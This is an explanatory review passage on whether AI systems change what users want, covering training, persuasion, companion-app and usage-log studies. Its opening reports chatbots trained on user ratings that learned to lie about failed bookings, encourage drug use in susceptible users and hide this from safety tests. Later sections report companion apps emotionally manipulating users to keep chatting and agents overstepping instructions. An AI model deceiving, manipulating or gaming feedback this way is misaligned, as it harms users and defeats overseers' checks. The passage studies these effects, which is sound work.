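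Language models gave such systems many more ways to influence people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, it learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved normally with the rest.

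In the experiment most relevant to Mira, a chatbot's travel-booking tool always failed, and users rated the chatbot poorly if it admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Williams and colleagues then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but steered more users away from booking. The filtering had pushed it towards changing what users wanted, which is harder to detect than lying.

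Mixing in safety training didn't help much, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but didn't remove the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were susceptible, tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model.

That chatbot could see signs of which users were susceptible. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't see such signs. They trained a model to be empathetic by rewarding it for the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50% across training runs, then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In half of the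 posts, the community had judged the poster to be at fault.

The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. That rate rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training. The model distinguished people at fault from the others as well as before, but it approved of both groups more readily. Training without any validation-seekers left the rate almost unchanged.

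Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. After training, the model's approval rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked it to say directly if they were wrong, compared with 13 points for those who made no request. The original model barely responded to such requests either, so training didn't remove a strong safeguard. This matters for measurement because people could state clearly what they wanted from the conversation and the reply hardly depended on it.

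When users stated their goals during training, the model learned to target them, much as in the 2024 experiments. It approved of validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. Training therefore changed the model's behavior slightly for all users when their goals were hidden, but substantially for some users when their goals were visible. An average over all users can reveal the small, general change but may miss the large change for some, as it did for Mira's anxious fellow customers.

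Zhang and colleagues also tested empathetic models that other developers had released. Five of the six usable models were more likely than the models they were built from to approve of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. In one, the approval rate rose from 30% to 64%. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because each pair of models differs in several ways, and a preregistered prediction about two of the models held for only one.

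RLHF may have a similar effect without any simulated users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user reveals in their message, and formally analyses how training on human rankings shifts a model towards doing so.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

Simulated users suit this subject well because researchers decide what they want and so know it exactly. Nobody can know Mira's earlier wants that well. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the share of users who seek validation, and let a chatbot give dangerous advice without hurting anyone.

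But the researcher also decides, roughly, how simulated users react. In one of the 2024 experiments, users who followed the chatbot's harmful suggestions always had a good experience and rated it highly. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give similar feedback. That argument is reasonable for the claim that training can produce manipulation, but the experiments don't measure how common such users are, or whether a real person would still want something different a month later.

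Comparisons with real conversations suggest that simulations can also go wrong in a less obvious way, by making users too agreeable. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that AI models are more sycophantic than the people they talk to, and that simulated users are more sycophantic still. Simulated users are very agreeable from their first reply and then grow more so, whereas real people's agreeableness rises only gently.

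In conversations with real people, sycophancy from either the user or the model increases it in the other, but when a simulated user becomes more sycophantic, the model becomes less so in the next turn. *PRISM-X* concludes that simulated conversations may look less and less like human ones as they go on.

This matters most for slow influence, which these training experiments barely cover. The conversations in the 2024 experiments lasted one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten. A simulation of Mira's ten years with her assistant would have to run far longer and might get even the direction of the feedback between them wrong.

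## Experiments with people: how far AI shifts attitudes and choices

Experiments with people measure how users react instead of relying on a designer's guess, and random assignment provides the comparison group that Mira's case lacks.

An AI system can change what someone believes, what they prefer or what they do, and any of these can change without the others. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure *attitudes*, or how much people agree with statements such as "everyone should have a guaranteed income". A person's attitude to a policy is close to a preference, but it also depends on what they believe the policy would do, and a survey answer doesn't separate the preference from the belief.

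### What one conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

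Other participants only read a 200-word persuasive message. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further than the message did, and one with GPT-4.5 moved it 52% further. That is roughly 10 points for a conversation and 7 for a message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or about 4 points.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving a model information about the person it was trying to persuade added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

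This kind of persuasion therefore seems to work largely by changing beliefs. Unlike a change in how much Mira cares about convenience, it might be partly undone by accurate information. The experiments didn't measure behaviour or test whether participants' underlying values had changed.

### Agreeing with a cause and acting on it

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, while a control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Willing participants could then sign on a separate web page with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only completed signatures.

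The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, the conversations also made people 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the petition's sponsor rather than switch it to another charity. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, which lets researchers compare results from different scales.) This all happened in a single session, so it isn't clear how long the change in attitudes lasted.

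The size of the effect on attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on behaviour. The researchers compared versions of the experiment that used different models or strategies. The correlation between a version's effect on attitudes and its effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. With only eight versions, though, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from −0.6 to 0.8, so there could still be a real relationship.

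How the persuasion worked provides better evidence. Attitudes changed more in the versions where participants said they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but signatures did not follow this pattern. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

The conversations also changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while they increased signing mostly among people who had. These supporters already had the preference and the option to act on it, and the conversation got them to do so. Their choices changed a great deal, although what they wanted hardly did. So a sudden change in what an assistant's users choose doesn't prove that the assistant has changed what they want, just as Mira's steady renewals don't prove that she is content.

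### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The participants in these experiments were taking a paid survey and discussing a topic someone else had picked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to study ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for eight more weeks.

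In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The instruction limited it to doing this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

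Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.07. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. If answers about a $1,500 monthly payment had been votes, the overt conversation would have shifted 21% of them and the covert arguments 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The covert effect was small partly because many people never encountered the arguments. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had picked the topic because it relates to jobs and money. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised it with a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which brought the share to 60%.

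Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those the argument reached was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07, still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The shorter discussion of basic income may explain some of the rest. The sentences that named it came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical overt one.

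In a smaller test during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. This test is more relevant to systems that people consult on the topic itself.

| What participants experienced | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments, averaged over the whole group | 0.034 |
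| The same, for those the arguments reached | 0.068 |
| A slanted discussion of social media | 0.168 |
| The same, three weeks later | 0.101 |
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

When the conversation was about the topic, a slant in the chatbot's answers moved attitudes about five times as far as the covert arguments did, and 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. Mira's situation is closer to this one because she consults her assistant about money, so it could slant its answers in every conversation. The eight-week result is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into unrelated conversations, but it is much weaker evidence about an adviser whose users ask about the choice its provider wants to influence.

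The experiment also can't show whether the effects of repeated arguments accumulate over years. Members of the covert group had, on average, only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and said they were slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and sent roughly as many messages over the eight weeks. Regulators who expect users to abandon a manipulative assistant should check whether they do, because people who say they are less willing to keep using it may use it just as much.

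### Leaving a companion app

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps, in which a chatbot acts as a friend or partner, respond when users try to leave. They tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly and say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so the figure for all six is 31%.

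In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and a prominent button for ending the conversation then appeared on the screen. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the manipulative replies or a neutral sign-off and said how likely they would be to give up the app.

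| The chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent | Intention to give up the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
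| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer, although they could have left at any moment, so counting or valuing their options would show no loss. Their wants mostly hadn't changed either. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone kept chatting after a manipulative reply, and in about 75% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. Curiosity and anger partly explained why people continued, but enjoyment didn't.

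The promise of one more thing works differently, arguably by giving people a new desire to hear what the chatbot had to say. Everyone who kept chatting after it showed curiosity. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It was the most effective reply and the least likely to drive customers away. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral sign-off but were no more inclined to give up the app.

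The delays were short, and the researchers ended every conversation after ten extra minutes. Their results don't show whether people delayed this way come back more often.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They used a distinction from addiction research between *liking* something (enjoying it) and *wanting* it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less.

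The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself, and at the other it was cold and formal. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. Yet their attachment to the relationship-seeking versions grew. They felt sadder when conversations with these versions ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and the difference widened.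 At the end they were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, which made no detectable difference to that interest a month later.

The rise in interest is the result closest to Mira's problem, because using an option strengthened people's preference for it while their other options stayed open. If we value options by current wants, AI companionship is now worth more to these people. But their own ratings of how engaging it was suggest it is worth less, and questionnaires on emotional and social health showed no benefit from the friendlier versions.

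The researchers also looked at individuals and found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. But most of them would probably have done so with a relationship-avoiding version too. The friendly versions increased the share by about 4 percentage points.

The evidence about wanting is limited. Sadness at the end of a conversation isn't quite the same as a desire for more, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The schedule fixed how often they used the chatbot, so they couldn't show a stronger desire by using it more. The closest thing to a behavioural test was an offer of extra time to say goodbye at the end. Overall, 44% accepted, but the rate was no higher on average for the relationship-seeking versions.

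People who had talked to the friendly versions were also 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious. This belief could strengthen a preference for AI company, but the trial didn't test that.

Developers usually train their models on people's ratings of single conversations, which is where the friendly versions had their biggest advantage. This training could therefore favour behaviour that people enjoy less over time but still want more of.

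### Switching an algorithm off again

If an AI system changes what people want, the change may last after the system is turned off. The best evidence comes from social media. In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, and a feed of posts selected and ordered by an algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

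Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The shift covered preferences, such as which policies should have priority, and opinions about the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off moved attitudes by 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison for switching off had 3,759 participants and the one for switching on had 1,206, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect.

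The likely explanation is that the algorithm showed people more conservative posts, and some began to follow the accounts that wrote them. Among people new to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The chronological feed also shows posts from the accounts people follow, so those who had switched to the algorithm were free to go back, but not to the same feed. When Gauthier and colleagues checked what they would see if they did, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never left.

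However, the researchers compared two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the difference, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ in other ways, such as how much they like to be in control. Switching the algorithm on for a random group and later off for half of it would be a more direct test.

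Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the few weeks the experiment lasted.

The result suggests that resetting or removing an AI system may not be a sufficient safeguard. If Mira's assistant had helped her choose her bank, news sources and other financial apps, she could delete it and still be using what she chose under its influence.

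### Whether people value options they wouldn't choose

Measures based on current wants give no value to options a person is certain not to choose, but many people don't judge options that way. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the health insurance of two imaginary patients who were identical except that their plans covered different hospitals. Each hospital had separate ratings out of 100 for staff and comfort. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better overall.

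The researchers count people as valuing freedom for its own sake if they prefer the plan they think offers more freedom even though its best hospital is no better. Of the participants who faced such a case, 85% did this at least once, and they did it in 48% of the cases they faced. Of those who had the chance, 34% preferred the freer plan at least once when its best hospital was worse.

The answers also depended on what the extra hospital was like. In the first row below, the original plan covers one hospital, rated 80 for staff and 75 for comfort. In the other rows, it covers two hospitals, one rated 70 for staff and 90 for comfort, and the other rated 71 and 89.

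| Hospital added (staff, comfort) | More freedom | Better plan | Worse plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71, 89 | 79% | 60% | 8% |
| 68, 88 | 67% | 41% | 15% |
| 60, 60 | 64% | 36% | 19% |
| 20, 30 | 55% | 25% | 28% |

A majority thought adding even a dreadful hospital to a plan gave the patient more freedom, as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule implies. When participants judged freedom, that rule was the best match for 38% of them, and 68% followed it or another rule based mainly on the number of options. But only a quarter thought the dreadful hospital made the plan better. When participants judged the plans as a whole, no single rule fitted more than a small minority. Indirect utility, which values a plan by its best hospital, fitted 14%.

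Uncertainty about what the patient will want might explain the first row, since one hospital has better staff and the other is more comfortable. That uncertainty can't explain the other rows, where the added hospital is worse on both ratings than one the patient already has. Some people seem to think that having an alternative is good in itself, as long as it isn't too bad.

These were judgements about other people's insurance, though, and the participants gave up nothing by making them. Ferreira and colleagues point to a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux in which people chose for themselves and valued a menu less than their favourite option on it, perhaps because they feared choosing badly.

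No one had tried to turn the participants against any of the hospitals, either. Their answers suggest asking customers like Mira whether they would mind if the rival closed. She might say yes even though she doesn't intend to use it. Her current wants would then count against the closure, and a measure based only on her ranking of the three options would miss this. But an assistant that can change which option she prefers may also be able to change how much she cares about having a choice, and none of these experiments tested that.

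## Usage data: what unused options look like in deployed systems

Experiments can isolate an AI system's effect on what people want, but few last more than a few weeks. Companies also hold logs of millions of people using AI for their own purposes. These logs record in detail which options people took, but they contain much less evidence of what people wanted, and almost none of what they wanted before they started using the AI.

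### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's assistant, during one week of December 2025. They count a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not true to their own values, or
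- their actions, including those an AI takes for them, do not fit their values.

One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, against her own values. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her view. In all three cases, she is still free to oppose the project.

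Sharma and colleagues' definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities. They count the woman whose comment misstates her view as disempowered, even though she can still write her own comment. They don't count someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars and uses GPS instead, though in Oberman's model of advice, a driver who can no longer find the way alone has lost some power. Even a prisoner can be empowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense if he understands his situation and acts on his values, whereas an option-value metric would score him low and the woman high.

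The definition doesn't settle every case where a person's wants change. If an assistant slowly changed what the woman valued, her actions would fit her new values, and someone would have to decide whether those values were really hers.

### How the study graded conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each one from "none" to "severe" for beliefs, value judgements and actions. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is severe.

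These grades measure the potential for disempowerment. A transcript seldom shows what the user values, or what they do after closing the chat. Someone who asks Claude for a break-up message and replies "perfect" may have found the words she was looking for or sent something she didn't mean. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. That position creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses it.

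Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Inauthentic value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Misaligned actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Handing over actions is the most common problem at the lower grades but the rarest at the top grade, which applies only when a user outsources many decisions across different parts of life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of problem, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development.

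The study counted disempowerment as actual only when the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret about a message Claude had drafted. It found signs of actual distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actual misaligned actions in 0.018%, but no cases involving value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the assistant, and people who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false.

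The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. To check the grader, Opus 4.5, a person labelled 50 conversations. The two gave the same grade 74% of the time and were within one grade of each other 96% of the time. That is decent agreement, but 50 conversations are too few to detect a low rate of false alarms. If the procedure wrongly graded one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the reported rate for beliefs. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates.

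In most of these conversations, users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer without being pushed by Claude. A test for manipulation that checks whether an AI system is pursuing its own aim could therefore miss most of these cases.

### A rising trend and better ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025.

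The rise has several possible explanations. People were rating more conversations on personal topics, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within the riskiest topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took months, and a new model should produce a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. As models improve, fewer users complain about basic failures, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. The share of positive ratings rose from 76% to 84%, which is consistent with this last explanation but doesn't prove it.

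Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, whether the risk was to their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with signs of actual harm to value judgements or actions were rated below average. This is partly a result of the method, since the grader counted regret as a sign of harm. But users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average.

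Training on ratings like these might teach models to produce more such conversations. Many developers use a *preference model*, which predicts which answer people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations ending in a message that could prompt a disempowering reply, such as a user asking for a verdict on their own worth, and kept the 360 that most reliably did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected the one it scored highest among N of them.

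The share of disempowering replies among those the preference model ranked highest hardly changed as N grew. A larger N pushes the choice harder towards whatever the model rewards, so the share would have risen if the model rewarded such replies and fallen if it penalised them. The preference model therefore didn't favour these replies, although users apparently did, and training on it wouldn't remove them. The test is rough, because the grader sometimes graded identical advice differently depending on whether the reply added a phrase like "but you know best".

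### Permission to refuse

*Who's in Charge?* didn't measure which options people left unused. The clearest figures on that come from AI agents that ask before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to request permission for each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests.

Very careful users or very careless ones could produce that figure. If 3% of requests are bad, a user who reads everything and refuses exactly the bad ones approves 97%. So does a user who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random, but that user lets through 97% of the bad requests.

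Anthropic ran an experiment that helps tell these users apart. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Contentment can't explain why so few refused, because hardly anyone wants to run a dangerous command. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

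People don't approve everything so readily. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that went beyond their instructions, in which 34 people approved or refused actions one at a time. Of these, 88% let the agent call an airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, and those whose rule told the agent to ask them first allowed the announcement 48% of the time. So this extra means of control didn't lead to more refusals, although the groups were small and not strictly comparable.

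Refusing can also take more effort than people can spare. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on a mode that approves everything. The alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. Many requests also showed a command without its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive person couldn't judge them. These users could have refused, and may have wanted to refuse some actions, but doing so carefully would have used up most of the time the agent saved them.

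A fall in the use of one option can hide a rise in another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in.

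That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a veto. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finally changing a default they never liked. Users who disliked working this way may also have left before their 750th session.

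### Low use as a reason to remove an option

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for individual and team subscribers, with a classifier to block risky actions. Anthropic used the 97% figure as part of its argument for the change. It also had better evidence, since the classifier stopped 89% of the planted commands that testers mostly let through. Users can still choose to approve each action, so a count of their options would show no change.

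OpenAI went further and withdrew an option from ChatGPT. It replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o within days after users protested. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and creativity people had missed (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found the replacement cold.

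A tenth of a percent of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people, since it had over 800 million weekly users by late 2025. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't give the number of users who could select GPT-4o, and a low share is weaker evidence of low interest if most users couldn't select it. Users who selected the model weren't guaranteed to get it, either. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive, regardless of which one the user had picked.

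*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. Some objected to losing the choice itself ("I want to be able to pick who I talk to"). But GPT-4o had been the default until then, so these people were losing an option they used. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026, covering both removals, and found many users arguing that the newer models were not an adequate replacement.

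Both collections consist of posts that carried the protest's hashtag, so they can't show whether the other 99.9% of users minded or how many people left. Wu and Lai both draw on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *exit* (leaving) and *voice* (complaining). People who quietly cancel a subscription don't post about it, and those who stay may do so because years of working habits would not transfer to another company's model.

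The protesters wanted GPT-4o after using it for a long time, and OpenAI had once had to correct the model for flattering people. Judged by what they wanted by then, the loss was real. But nobody recorded what they had wanted from an assistant before they used GPT-4o, so their heavy use is as hard to interpret as non-use.

Other figures for switching depend on whether the user or the system chooses the model. Before GPT-5, people who wanted a slower *reasoning model* for a hard question generally had to pick one from a menu. After GPT-5 came out, daily use of such models rose from under 1% to 7% of free users and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025). But GPT-5 came with a router that automatically chooses between quick and slow models, as OpenAI explained at its launch. Use could therefore have risen without any change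 in what people wanted, and the low use before GPT-5 doesn't necessarily mean that people had considered reasoning models and decided against them.

### One record, three histories

An invented example shows why a rate of use can't settle the cause. A thousand people use an assistant, and in one year 50 of them switch to a rival. All three of the earlier explanations for staying put, contentment, reliance and changed wants, can produce that record:

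| | Wanted to switch before using the assistant | Want to switch now | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contentment | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reliance | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Changed wants | 500 | 50 | 50 |

The provider's logs contain only the last column. A survey of current users would fill in the middle column and identify the 450 people who stay because of habit, but it couldn't distinguish people who are content from people whose wants have changed. That requires asking people what they want before they start using the system.

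A comparison group helps because people's wants also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If the rival doubled its prices, the number of people wanting to switch might fall from 500 to 50 even if the assistant had no influence. The number would then fall by about as much among similar people who had never used the assistant.

If people later say they wish they hadn't sent a message, something has probably gone wrong. But a lack of regret is harder to interpret, because they may be content or may have come to want what they got. The people who had adopted false beliefs gave high ratings, so silence is not reliable evidence of approval.

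A break from the assistant could separate reliance from contentment and changed wants. If 1,000 people went without it for a month and then chose again, many of the 450 who had stayed out of habit should move to the rival. People who were content, or whose wants had changed, should come back. But habits can return, and some effects outlast the break, as they did for X users who kept following accounts they had found through its algorithm. GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 was an accidental experiment of this kind, but it lasted only days, and the posts about it came from people upset enough to protest.

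Even with all of this, an analyst couldn't tell whether the 450 people whose wants had changed had learned something true or been misled. Telling the two apart requires a test that varies the facts. The planted command is a simple example of such a test and shows that they are practical with a thousand people.

### Companies studying their own products

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so their results would miss a gradual change in what a user wants over a year of pleasant chats. They recommend following users across many conversations, interviewing them and running randomised trials. Their data also cover only Claude, and Anthropic has since released newer models that may behave differently.

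*Who's in Charge?* lists two of its four authors under Anthropic, and Anthropic's models did the grading. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its grading instructions are public, so another company could repeat the study on its own users, but outsiders can't repeat it on the original conversations because they are private. Still, the finding that users prefer potentially disempowering conversations is awkward for Anthropic, which makes it easier to believe.

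The approval figures deserve more suspicion because Anthropic published them to justify a change to its product. The Next Web raised a similar concern about a study of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The study reported that active users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, and all its statistics came from OpenAI, which profits from that growth.

An independent auditor with access to the logs could check such figures, but still wouldn't learn what people wanted before they started using the system, because the provider's logs begin only then.
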